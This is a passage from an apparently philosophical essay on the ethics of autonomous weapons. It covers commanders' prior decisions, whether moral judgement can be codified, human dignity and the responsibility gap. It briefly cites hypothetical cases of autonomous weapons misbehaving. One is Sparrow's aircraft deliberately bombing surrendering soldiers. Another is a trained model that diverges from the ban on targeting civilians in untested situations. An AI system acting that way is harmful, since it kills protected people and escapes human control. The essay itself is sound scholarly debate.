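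He thinks a commander must still pay attention to what happens after activation. A commander who foresaw that compassion would tempt him to call off the attack has no new reason to do so when he feels it, but he does have one if he learns that many more people will die than he predicted. If he cannot recall a weapon that will take a long time to arrive, he may even have a duty to warn the target. This distinction is sensible, but it assumes that somebody can still learn the new facts, and in the flooded village the colonel may be asleep.

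Kate Devitt's 2023 proposal for advance control directives would turn the earlier decision into a formal document. She models them on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would authorise an autonomous system's actions before a mission, after proper deliberation. The directives are meant for operations too fast for a person to follow or too slow for anyone to keep concentrating. A directive for the gun might specify the stretch of road, the hours, the officer who authorised it, and that the authority ends if the river floods or the villagers return.

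Such a document would make it much easier to establish what the colonel had decided. The medical comparison is weaker because the colonel's directive concerns other people, who have not agreed to it, rather than his own body. Also, when a patient develops a condition he never imagined, a doctor at the bedside can consider what he would have wanted. Nobody is beside the gun to consider what the colonel would have wanted in a flood unless the army stations someone there, and that person would be exercising judgement on the spot.

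### Whether the colonel has delegated anything

The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta objects to the use of such weapons. He argues that the laws of war give combatants the duty to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that combatants may not delegate that duty to a machine.

Baker and Heller would answer that the colonel has delegated nothing, because the gun decides nothing. MacIntosh instead sees a precedent for delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, since commanders already leave such decisions to subordinates and cannot say in advance who will be killed. These answers are hard to accept together, because a commander's relationship with a lieutenant is a precedent for using the gun only if the colonel delegates something to the gun too.

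MacIntosh's precedent does not answer Chengeta's objection, because a lieutenant is himself bound by the laws of war. He can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can try him if he obeys one. When a commander delegates to him, the duty to judge the attack passes to another human being who is closer to the attack.

Baker's answer is better, but it works only if the colonel made the judgement that the law requires. In the closed airspace, a commander can make it for every aircraft at once, because the reason for attacking one applies to all of them. At the roadside, the law requires a judgement about whether this man is taking part in hostilities, and the colonel has judged only that people who dig there at night usually are. Chengeta's objection is therefore stronger when the people within the weapon's reach differ more from one another.

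### Renic and Schwarz's reply to Heller

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, the political theorists Schwarz and Renic agree with Heller that machines do not make decisions as humans do. They say critics never needed to claim otherwise. They worry that a machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement. They ask whether programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is the same as deciding to kill in the moment, and whether both involve enough human agency.

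They also reject his precedents. The systems that worry them most will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters than CAPTOR or the Mark 46 did, and with much more autonomy. In reconnaissance by fire, they say, a soldier who does not know whom he is shooting at still understands what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for it.

Heller answered in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He asks why a human decision at the moment of each killing should make war any less violent, and says that Schwarz and Renic never explain this. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can comply with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would there, and that the state that wants to use it must prove this. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon meet this standard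 in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities they may take decades to meet it or never do so. He adds that his position is falsifiable, unlike theirs, which in his view rests on faith in humanity.

It is a good challenge, but it doesn't answer the question they asked. Heller's prediction about compliance is falsifiable. His earlier claim, that whoever sets the targeting rules has decided to kill, is about what counts as a decision, and no accuracy test could confirm or refute it. The weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do even if programming one is quite different from deciding to kill a particular person.

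The two acts do seem to differ. An officer who watches the digger through a camera and orders the shot has judged, rightly or wrongly, that this man should be killed. If the gun fires because a colonel programmed it the previous evening, the colonel has also caused a death, but has judged only that anyone who meets a description should be killed. Legislators and judges differ in a similar way. The difference may matter very little when everyone who meets the description is a lawful target, as in the closed airspace, but it matters a great deal to a farmer who meets a description meant for people planting bombs.

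### Foreseeability and elapsed time

To defend the view that nothing has been replaced, Heller and Baker need to show that the person who activates a weapon can foresee what kinds of people and things it will attack, including by mistake. Heller quotes a weaker claim by the legal scholar Tim McFarland, that a weapon remains an instrument of the people who develop and use it even if nobody could have foreseen what it did. This may be enough to show that the weapon is not an independent decision-maker, but it does not show that a person judged the attack beforehand, because nobody can judge an attack he could not have foreseen. A colonel who released a weapon he did not understand might deserve blame for every death it caused without ever having considered whether those people should die.

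Schwarz and Renic argue that this problem will grow as engineers train weapons on data instead of only programming them, because small differences between the training data and the battlefield may change what a weapon does. A commander would then need evidence of how the weapon behaves in places like the one where he plans to use it, because reading the rules beforehand would not be enough. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* calls for realistic tests of this kind and suggests that many designs based on machine learning will fail them.

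Defenders also need to show that the earlier judgement will still be correct when the weapon fires. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each day that the villagers will return to the road. The colonel's assumption that they are away has a 95 per cent chance of being true after one day, but only about 49 per cent after 14 days (0.95¹⁴). He could switch the gun off each morning and check the village before switching it on again. The longer he leaves it running unchecked, the less plausible it is that the gun is carrying out a judgement about the people who are there now.

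Critics have to explain what a decision at the last moment adds to a well-informed one made shortly before. A torpedo takes time to reach a submarine, and a long-range missile may fly for many minutes after launch. If any delay between the decision and the death were wrong, these weapons would be wrong too. Critics could say that the delay is dangerous because circumstances may change, but a short time limit, a small area or a reliable means of recall would meet much of that objection. Or they could say that whoever kills must understand, at the moment of killing, what it means to kill a person. That objection would apply even in the closed airspace, with a delay of only a few seconds and no civilian within a hundred kilometres.

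## The argument that moral judgement cannot be written down as rules

Arkin's ethical governor and Heller's colonel both depend on someone having written a suitable rule before the weapon encounters anyone. Many philosophers doubt that anyone could write such rules for moral decisions, however long they spent. Most of their arguments predate autonomous weapons, and some predate computers.

### Aristotle and Kant on applying a rule

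In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls the ability to see what a particular situation requires *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons contrast practical wisdom with good character by describing a nice teenager who wants to do right and usually reacts with the right feelings. This is enough in ordinary situations, but he can't yet tell when to set a rule aside or what to do instead.

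Aristotle thought that laws need correcting for a similar reason. A lawmaker has to use general terms, and sooner or later the wording covers a case he would have made an exception for. Whoever faces that case should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. The soldier who holds his fire because the river has flooded corrects the army's rule about diggers in this way.

Immanuel Kant gave a different argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To use a rule, a person must decide whether it applies to the case. If a second rule is meant to decide this, they must decide whether that rule applies too, and so on without end. At some point they must recognise that a rule applies without consulting another rule. Kant concluded that people can practise judgement but nobody can teach it, and he called it "mother-wit".

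Suppose a rule permits soldiers to fire on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Under a second rule, burying a bomb beside a supply road counts as taking part. Under a third, an object is treated as a bomb if it is cylindrical and between 40 and 80 centimetres long. Someone still has to judge whether a blurred shape on a thermal camera is cylindrical.

This regress shows that rules don't apply themselves, but not that only a person can end it. In a computer, it ends in circuits that switch on or off without consulting any rule. The program measures the shape at 61 centimetres, the test comes out true, and the regress stops. That may be the wrong place to stop, because the shape could be a drainpipe. To rule out machines, a critic would also have to show that no mechanical stopping point gives good enough answers to moral questions.

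### McDowell on what a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) comes closer to arguing that moral judgement cannot be written down as rules. His main example is kindness. A kind person reliably recognises what kindness requires in each situation. McDowell denies that anyone could write down a general principle from which this could be deduced, given the facts of the case. However subtle the code, he argues, its author would meet cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even if they had not changed their mind. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part.

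Moral judgement is hard to write down as rules partly because several concerns can bear on one situation. For example, someone on the way to a party learns that a friend is in trouble, and stays to talk. They could have dwelt on how pleasant the party would be, but they saw the friend's trouble as the fact that mattered. McDowell thinks no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could replace this kind of perception.

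Arkin's governor relies on such a ranking, in which a single prohibition overrides any number of obligations. That probably prevents more wrongful deaths than it causes. But if a gunman beside a cemetery wall were shooting patients in a clinic across the street, the prohibition on attacking targets near a cultural landmark would stop the robot from firing at him. The programmers could add an exception for gunmen who are killing patients, but McDowell would expect them to need another later.

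McDowell also tries to explain why people assume that a formula must exist. They think a person can judge consistently only if guided by some principle. He responds with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2, writes the series correctly up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting that he is going on in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit both the ordinary rule and his strange one, so they could not show that he had grasped a rule guaranteeing the next step. McDowell thinks that confidence in other people's next steps rests on shared human responses, even when there is a formula. He doesn't conclude that anyone should worry about arithmetic, and on his view the lack of a formula in morality is likewise no sign that moral judgements are arbitrary.

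This argument removes one reason for believing that a complete moral code must exist. It does not show that a machine couldn't follow one, because the same argument applies to adding 2, which a pocket calculator can do. McDowell bases the further claim that morality has no formula mostly on the experience of finding exceptions, and says that codification should seem implausible to "an unprejudiced eye". That experience is good evidence that the codes people have tried are incomplete, but weaker evidence that every possible code would be.

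### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism offers an explanation of why exceptions to moral rules keep appearing. It rests on holism about reasons. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, he thinks a fact that supports an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act.

For example, a soldier who fires over the heads of some villagers will frighten them, which ordinarily counts against firing. But if they are walking towards a minefield in the dark and cannot hear him shout, frightening them is his reason to fire. A program that always counted frightening civilians against an action would wrongly count it against firing here.

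An opponent could reply that the fright is still bad, but that saving the villagers' lives matters more. On this view, the deeper reasons always count the same way. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity discusses an intermediate position, weak particularism, on which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. The fact that an act would kill an innocent person, for example, seems always to count against it.

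Particularists can accept that moral principles exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version denies only that good moral thinking depends on them. On this view, principles are at best crutches, and they may lead a morally sensitive person into error. Generalists hold that moral thinking depends on a suitable supply of principles.

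W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought there are general principles about prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, which hold unless a more important duty conflicts with them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, he saw no use in looking for principles without exceptions about what a person should do overall. If Ross is right, programmers could give a weapon a complete list of the things that matter and still have no rule for deciding between them when they conflict.

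### From moral philosophy to autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used these ideas against autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that better sensors could not answer. With its steps spelled out, their first objection runs as follows:

1. A computer-controlled weapon can do only what its programmed instructions determine.
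2. It could therefore exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable.
3. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
4. So the weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.
5. Deciding whom to kill in war requires moral judgement.
6. So there is a serious moral reason against leaving that decision to the weapon.

Purves and his co-authors cite McDowell and Dancy for the third premise, but they also cite philosophers who are friendlier to rules, such as John Stuart Mill, who wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. The premise could therefore hold even if particularism were false.

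They take no position on whether moral judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, but they think a programmed weapon would lack all three. They draw partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that formal rules cannot reproduce the unspoken know-how behind human decisions.

Purves and colleagues admit that their premises might be false, but argue that if the premises are true, no future engineering will make them false. They think the reason against using these weapons could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, so they do not argue for an absolute ban. They also accept that a machine might be better at establishing facts and at acting on time. They reply that it would still make moral mistakes, and support this with a second objection, about acting for the right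 reasons.

### No adequate rules, or too many to write

In *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, Arandjelović distinguishes a strong version of the third premise, that no set of rules can capture moral decision-making, from a weak version, that any adequate set would be too complex to write in practice.

Groff and Symons defend the strong version of this argument. They say that a very short rule exists, which is to do what a person with practical wisdom would do, so length is not the problem. But nobody can program that rule without already having a way to find out what that person would do.

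The strong version, taken literally, seems to claim too much. A digital camera can produce only a finite number of different ten-second recordings. If each recording had a right response, a table pairing recordings with responses would exist in the mathematical sense, though no computer could store it. A defender could object that the recording doesn't determine the right response, because the same recording might call for a different response the day after a ceasefire. That is true, but it shows only that the machine needs more information, since a soldier who hadn't heard about the ceasefire would make the same mistake.

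The strong version is reduced to the claim that nobody could fill in the table without judging each case individually, because the right answers follow no simpler pattern that a programmer could write down. This is still a serious obstacle to deciding by rule.

The weak version depends much more on the task. If the right response at the roadside depends on 30 facts, each either true or false, there are about 1.07 billion combinations (2³⁰), and a person deciding one per second without a break would need 34 years to finish. A far shorter list might still cover nearly everything the weapon met, because most combinations would never occur and many would call for the same response. In the closed airspace, where every aircraft without a friendly code is a target, one condition may be enough. Engineers could therefore overcome the weak version by choosing a narrower task, but the strong version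 would still apply to any task that required moral judgement.

### Three difficulties in following the law

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) asks whether a machine could follow the laws of war, leaving aside whether it could be moral. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, says Arkin treats legal compliance as a modest standard because people overlook how much they do when they follow a law.

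Rules come in very different kinds. A computer command gives an exact condition and an exact action, which is partly why an operating system can need about 100 million lines of code. A moral rule, such as one about treating people with respect, covers countless situations without listing any. Laws mostly fall between these extremes, and they may require, forbid or permit an action. People handle such differences easily. As a child, Schieman could tell that an order from his parents had a different kind of authority from the rules of a game he had chosen to play, but programmers would have to find a way to represent that difference.

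The wording of rules can also be ambiguous. *Additional Protocol I* requires armed forces to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. How much this demands depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", which communities may interpret differently. People also leave much unsaid. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he probably means that the boy should never do so unless someone is physically harming him. He considers adding "unless it is strictly necessary", but that phrase is as open to interpretation as the original rule.

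The greatest difficulty is that most laws cannot be applied in isolation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination in war, which someone who knew only the text might not guess. Rules can also conflict. The First Geneva Convention protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In counterinsurgencies, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles, even when these appeared to be helping the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Such an attack may be lawful, but it defeats the purpose of the convention's protection for ambulances.

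Some of these examples are harder for a programmer than others. Lawyers can interpret the 1907 rule once, and the programmer can encode their conclusion. But each unmarked vehicle must be judged separately, since one may be carrying a dying man and the next a crate of rifles. Schieman doesn't claim that the difficulties are insoluble, because humans have evidently solved them, so his argument supports only the weak version of the thesis. It may also help explain why soldiers break the law as often as they do.

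### What no program can check

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) offers what looks like a mathematical proof that machines cannot always act morally. It describes a situation in which one of two choices is clearly right and all the information is available, but no computer is guaranteed to find the right one.

An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch, and a robot must decide whether to detain her. The robot should detain her if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise let her go. She has handed over the complete source code, which determines the answer.

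The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. If someone had a checker that always answered this correctly, they could use it to build a contrary program. This program takes any program's code and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own code. If the checker outputs yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if it outputs no, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker says it will do. The checker is therefore wrong about this program, so no checker that is always correct can exist.

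The robot cannot always recognise dangerous switch software, even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly, within c·n + c steps for an input of n bits, where c is a fixed number. For any program B, she could write switch software that simulates B for n steps on an input of n bits, and sends the train onto the occupied track if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but some input makes it cause an accident if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

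Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which drones land on suspicious vehicles and inspect the vehicles' autopilot code. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the code is malicious.

The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it may still be possible to check the program in a particular weapon. Designers can keep a program simple enough to verify, and Arkin's constraints are fairly simple. If they used 20 true-or-false assertions, there would be 1,048,576 combinations (2²⁰). An ordinary computer could go through them all and confirm that the constraint checker never permits an attack that a listed prohibition forbids. Englert and his co-authors similarly want manufacturers to supply a computer-checkable proof that each system's software meets its specification. They also concede that the impossible cases may be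 rare and artificial.

Most weapons would not have to judge other programs. The gun at the roadside has to determine whether a man is burying a bomb, and the theorem does not apply to that question. Even the drone inspecting autopilots could avoid killing innocent people by testing possible inputs one after another on a copy of the code, and attacking only after finding one that produced a deliberate crash. It would never attack a vehicle with safe software, though it might discover malicious software too late. The paper contains no claim that a human inspector would do better.

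Checking a program against its specification also does not solve McDowell's problem. Even if engineers proved that the gun fires only at people who dig within five metres of the road after dark, it would still kill the farmer.

### Principles that still need judgement

Brad Hooker is a generalist who thinks the right moral rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best results. He questions whether holism about reasons supports particularism. A principle can include its own conditions, for instance that a promise gives a reason to act unless someone obtained it by fraud. A promise can then give a reason in one case and not in another under the same principle. Dancy distinguishes reasons from the conditions that enable or disable them. Hooker thinks this distinction is unnecessary and would not establish particularism even if it were sound.

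Hooker has also argued that people who followed no principles would be hard to trust, because others could not predict what they would do. An imperfect rule can therefore be worth having because other people can rely on it, which matters particularly in war. A fighter who is thinking of surrendering needs to know that the other side won't shoot anyone with raised hands, and he can't be sure of that if each soldier decides case by case.

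None of this shows that a machine could apply the principles. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker accepts that working out whether a rule applies can require sensitivity, imagination, interpretation and attention to detail. He can therefore reject particularism and still agree with Purves and his co-authors that no list of rules removes the need for judgement. *Virtues and rules* complains that attacking "algorithmic" ethics has become one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in philosophy. The complaint is fair when the attack is aimed at philosophers like Hooker, who never proposed applying rules mechanically, but a computer program does apply its rules that way.

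Arandjelović offers a more sceptical explanation, that nobody can codify morality because people judge inconsistently and disagree with one another. He concludes that critics who demand a complete code are asking more of machines than of humans. Inconsistency surely explains some failures, but not the case McDowell describes, in which someone's view has stayed the same and the code they wrote still gives an answer they reject.

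Arandjelović also argues that interpretation must itself be mechanical, because the brain obeys the laws of physics. His argument, if right, suggests that a machine could judge, but it does not show that programmers could write that judgement out in advance as rules about shovels and drainpipes.

### Doing well without a complete code

A set of rules may prevent many wrongful deaths without capturing all of morality. In a hypothetical example, soldiers wrongly kill 20 people in every 100 attacks because they misread what they see. Over the same number of attacks, a machine with better sensors wrongly kills five people for that reason and three more because it applies a rule to a case the rule doesn't fit. The machine kills 12 fewer people but makes a kind of mistake that the soldiers did not make. Burri would reduce that kind of mistake by restricting such weapons to settings where the rules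 nearly always fit.

This is a good answer to anyone who argues that programmed weapons must kill more innocent people because moral judgement cannot be written down as rules. But the three extra deaths might not be spread evenly. A soldier who fails to realise that the river has flooded may shoot one farmer, whereas if the same program controls guns on 40 roads, all 40 may fire on farmers that night. An army would need to know both how often its rules fail and how many weapons would fail together.

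Trained models raise a different problem for the argument, because nobody writes moral rules for them to follow. The first premise is true of them, since they do run on instructions, but those instructions specify how to multiply and add numbers. In the second premise, "codifiable" means that someone could state moral judgement as principles. A model might respond to cases as a good judge would even if no such principles existed, just as a person can recognise a face without being able to describe it.

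Groff and Symons argue that training does not solve the problem, because a trained system can only extend patterns from its examples and must decide arbitrarily which of two competing values should come first. They think it could at best behave like the nice teenager in their example. Their argument is partly a prediction about performance, which tests of current systems could contradict.

Schieman is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that a machine need only comply with the law, whether or not it represents the law explicitly. But he points out that complying with a rule is not the same as following it. When he types at his desk with his shoes on, he complies with a possible rule that people must wear shoes while using a computer, though no such rule guides him. A model trained on lawful attacks might likewise learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians without learning the ban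 itself. What it learned could match the ban in every test and then differ from it in an untested situation, much as Wittgenstein's pupil added 2 correctly until he reached 1,000.

McDowell's account of moral education makes it harder to dismiss trained models because they have no code of rules. He says that children learn from a few examples, with some talk about why each action was right, and then deal with new cases without a formula. Engineers also train models on examples without giving them a formula. But McDowell thinks that children can judge new cases correctly because they share a human nature and a way of life with their teachers. A model trained on thermal recordings of people digging has never needed to water a field, but it might still learn to recognise a farmer digging for that purpose if the recordings contain enough of what a person who knew about farming would notice.

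## The argument that killing requires a moral agent

Suppose engineers built a roadside gun that fired only at people burying bombs and never at farmers. Nobody could complain that its rules, or whatever it used instead of rules, had failed to fit the case. Some philosophers would still object that the gun would be killing people without being able to recognise a moral reason or answer for what it does. To isolate this objection, they grant that the machine chooses correctly and ask whether the man burying the bomb still has grounds for complaint.

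Many people feel that someone killed by a machine has a complaint that someone killed by a human combatant does not. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have had difficulty explaining why the difference should matter much.

### Killing for the right reasons

Besides their argument about codifiability, Purves and colleagues raised an objection that would apply even if machines made no moral mistakes. They hold that anyone who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons, and that a machine does not act for reasons at all.

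One of their examples is a racist who hates everyone of a certain ethnicity. When an army made up mostly of such people invades his country, he enlists because the war lets him kill them. He never harms a civilian, and he attacks only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to attack. A comrade in the same trench fights the same way and kills just as many of the same enemies, but he does it to stop the invasion. Most people would think the racist does something wrong, or at least that a commander who could send only one of them should send the comrade. Since the outcomes are the same, the fault must lie in the racist's reasons for killing.

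A machine doesn't hate anyone, so this case alone cannot show that using one to kill is wrong. Purves and colleagues therefore add a sociopath. He takes no pleasure in killing and follows his orders, but he doesn't see the fact that an act would end somebody's life as a reason against it. They think people should be uneasy about sending him to fight, and that an autonomous weapon is like him. On the accounts they cite, taking something as a reason involves an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. The fact that a man is burying a bomb may cause the gun to fire, but in their view the gun has not taken that fact as a reason to fire.

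Armies already recruit some sociopaths, because they are difficult to screen out. Purves and his co-authors regret this, but they think it would be much worse for a state to adopt a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war, and that buying autonomous weapons would be a policy of that kind.

Some of the unease about both soldiers may come from doubt that they would behave as described. It is hard to imagine a man who longs to kill people of one ethnicity without also imagining what he would do to a prisoner when nobody was watching. A machine that always chose correctly would not raise this worry. If the racist soldier behaves exactly as his comrade does, he is still a worse man, but it is less clear that he has wronged the enemy soldier he shot. The gun has no character to be bad, so the objection needs the stronger claim that the wrong motive wrongs the victim. Just war theory,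 the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight, offers some support, since it has included a requirement of right intention since at least Augustine. The law mostly leaves out this sort of intention, which some writers justify on the grounds that intentions are hard to verify.

Missiles and mines have no reasons either. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, whereas an ordinary mine does not. They accept the awkward result that a mine sophisticated enough to spare civilians would face a serious moral objection that an ordinary mine does not. They still think the sophisticated mine could be an improvement, because one must weigh the objection against the civilians the mine would save.

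Heller and Baker would deny that the weapon chooses anything, and would look instead at the reasons of the people who deployed it. If the colonel set up the gun to protect convoy drivers, he acted for a good reason. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* also considers the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons, and concludes that this gives no grounds for preferring even ideal troops to autonomous weapons.

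### Respect for an enemy

Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes more than most critics do, accepting that robots might tell lawful targets from unlawful ones more reliably than people when attacking ships, tanks and aircraft in a limited area. He then draws on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel for an objection that would apply even if they did.

Nagel thought that people must treat one another as persons even when they are trying to kill one another. Whatever someone does to an enemy should be a response to him that he could recognise as one. If a soldier shoots a man who is firing at him, the man can understand why, but if the soldier shoots the man's daughter to make him stop, he is using her as a means to stop her father. On this view, distinction is a form of respect, because asking whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that he may have a right not to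 be attacked. Sparrow argues that when a robot picks the target, nobody relates to the target in this way, and in some sense nobody has decided whether he should live or die.

Sparrow also recognises that his argument is weakest where it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relation holds between the target and the officer who launched it. That officer may not know whom he will kill, but the same is true of people who use cruise missiles and mines, as it was with Heller's torpedoes. Sparrow adds that the comparison might instead make people more uncomfortable about those weapons.

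So Sparrow falls back on what using a robot expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead man, even though it causes him no suffering and societies differ over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks that sending a robot to kill someone treats him like vermin, and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to using robots this way. One objection is that the target might die from the same Hellfire missile whether it came from a crewed helicopter, a piloted drone or a robot. Sparrow replies that the officer chose the robot as the weapon, and that this choice is what insults the target.

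On this basis he wants a treaty that would class autonomous weapons as evil in themselves. He does not base that category on a weapon's inability to spare civilians. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), his rejoinder to Jenkins and Purves, points out that even anti-personnel mines can be used around a fixed installation, in a marked field fenced to keep civilians out.

Conventions change, however. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) note that shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout tills but soon got used to them. They say that only someone with a romantic idea of chivalry now thinks it disrespectful to kill with artillery. They expect people to become just as used to robots, after which sending one would no longer be an insult. This is a serious problem for a permanent ban that rests on convention alone. But it does not show that armies may use the weapons now,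 because until the convention changes, using them would still wrong the people it insults.

### The man who cannot plead

Christof Heyns, the former United Nations investigator, objected to killing by machines on grounds of human dignity. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, quotes his demand that somebody "apply his or her mind" to each use of force and sign off on it. Heyns argued that a death is otherwise arbitrary, and that someone facing a machine cannot appeal to its humanity. A man caught burying a bomb might shout to a soldier that militants are holding his son and will kill the boy unless he obeys. The soldier might believe him, or might be unable to shoot a man who was begging, but his plea would have no effect on an autonomous gun.

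Haiden replies that a machine built to preserve life could stop as soon as someone threw down his weapon. Surrendering to it might even be safer, since human captors sometimes torture their prisoners. This answers the worry about surrender. The law protects someone who surrenders, and a programmer can try to write a rule for that protection, but someone who pleads may be asking another person to spare him even though he has no claim to it.

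Soldiers often give their targets no chance to plead either. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, mentions the NATO pilots who bombed Serbian targets from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw the people they killed. He also rejects the charge of arbitrariness, arguing that someone who programs a weapon to attack enemy combatants has decided to kill combatants, and the machine only selects which of them dies. When a soldier fires a mortar at an enemy position, the only explanation of why one man died and the man beside him lived may likewise be that the dead man was in the wrong place. If the mortar does not violate the dead man's dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why the machine's selection should.

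His comparison works best for uniformed soldiers, who, on the traditional view he adopts, have no moral claim against being attacked in combat. It works less well at the roadside, where each man's case is different. By hypothesis, the perfect gun gets every case right, but it kills each man without any person having considered him.

Haiden thinks people find killing by machines abhorrent because something without consciousness kills someone who has it. A machine has no experience, so it could not see a person as someone with his own view of the world, even if it did more to spare him than an exhausted soldier would and could be said to think about the value of his life. Haiden compares this to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The critic is conscientious and the pianist may be glad of the publicity, but Haiden thinks the paper has wronged him. However,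 he doubts that a dignified death always requires a killer who appreciates life, and he leaves open which acts express respect. A bored gunner who fires without giving the target a thought would also meet the requirement that the killer be conscious, but this does the victim no good.

The people at risk might also prefer robots to human soldiers if the robots were more accurate. Sparrow discusses a claim by Brian Williams that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did far more damage. Suppose villagers likewise chose robots over frightened and badly trained nineteen-year-olds. Sparrow calls such consent coerced, because the attacker is in effect telling them to accept one danger or face a worse one. He is right that their choice would not give anyone permission to attack the village, but it would still be evidence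 of which danger they think worse. If the objection concerns their dignity, it seems odd to insist on human soldiers against their wishes when this would get more of them killed. Sparrow finds it unsettling to ignore what they want, though he thinks the real force of the argument from their preference comes from the number of deaths.

### An authority that only people can hold

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has campaigned for a ban, thinks the wrong occurs earlier, when an army hands over the decision to kill. He argues that the authority to begin using lethal force can be delegated only to someone who can be responsible for using it. A general can delegate it down to a private because every level has a responsible human being, and each superior must oversee the people below. Chengeta finds a similar duty in the laws of war, but Asaro thinks it is a moral duty regardless of the law.

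He draws on the idea of due process. He thinks a computer that reached the same verdicts as a good judge would still deny defendants justice, because they have a right to question whether a rule should apply to them and to have a person consider the answer. No level of performance would change his mind. If a machine could tell fighters from civilians better than any soldier, he would use it to advise the soldier, who would then decide.

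The comparison with a court is less helpful in war than in policing. Nobody gives an enemy soldier a hearing before shelling his barracks, and the law allows the attack even if he is asleep. Asaro wants an informed human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. If a decision to shell everyone in the barracks is enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same barracks may also have met his requirement. If someone must consider each person separately, much ordinary artillery fire is also wrong. Asaro could accept that conclusion, and many people would agree with him about anti-personnel mines, but his principle would then no longer be an objection only to machines.

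His proposal for an advisory machine also has a military drawback. As Sparrow explains, waiting for a person slows the weapon and requires a communications link, and armies want autonomous weapons partly to avoid both. Such a link is possible for a gun beside a road, which could have a cable to a guard post, but not for a submarine that must stay silent to survive.

Leveringhaus instead defends the human decision because a person can decline to kill. Soldiers have often held their fire even when ordered to shoot, but an autonomous weapon that has selected a target will carry out its program. Deploying one therefore removes the chance to reconsider at the point of firing. That chance matters even when the target has no right to be spared, because pity or mercy can be a good reason not to kill someone whom a soldier is allowed to kill. If the soldier watching the road sees that the bomber is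 about fifteen and crying, he might let the boy run even if the law permits him to shoot.

One might object that if sparing the boy was the better choice, a machine that always chose correctly would have spared him too. Leveringhaus's argument would then apply only to machines that make mistakes. To avoid this, he has to say that a person's ability to refuse matters even when nobody should refuse. That is plausible if one thinks a killing is more fully a person's act when the person could have stopped. It is harder to see what value the ability to refuse has for a target whom everyone agrees the soldier should shoot.

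Leveringhaus admits that modern weapons have already reduced soldiers' power to refuse to kill. A bomber pilot must still decide to press a button, while someone supervising an automatic system may have almost no time to override it. He also accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency, because he does not think soldiers owe it to their targets to refuse. Under his argument, defenders of autonomous weapons must therefore show that the weapons would save that many lives. An army could preserve the power to refuse without letting soldiers kill at will by having a program like Arkin's block unlawful attacks and requiring a person to approve each attack the program allowed.

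### When nobody can answer for a death

In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave the responsibility gap its name. He was writing about machines that adapt their behaviour to their surroundings, so that nobody can fully predict what they will do. Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Simpson and Müller quote his example, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asked who should face trial here, and rejected each candidate:

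- The designers built the machine to learn and to act in ways they had not scripted, so they could neither predict nor control what it did.
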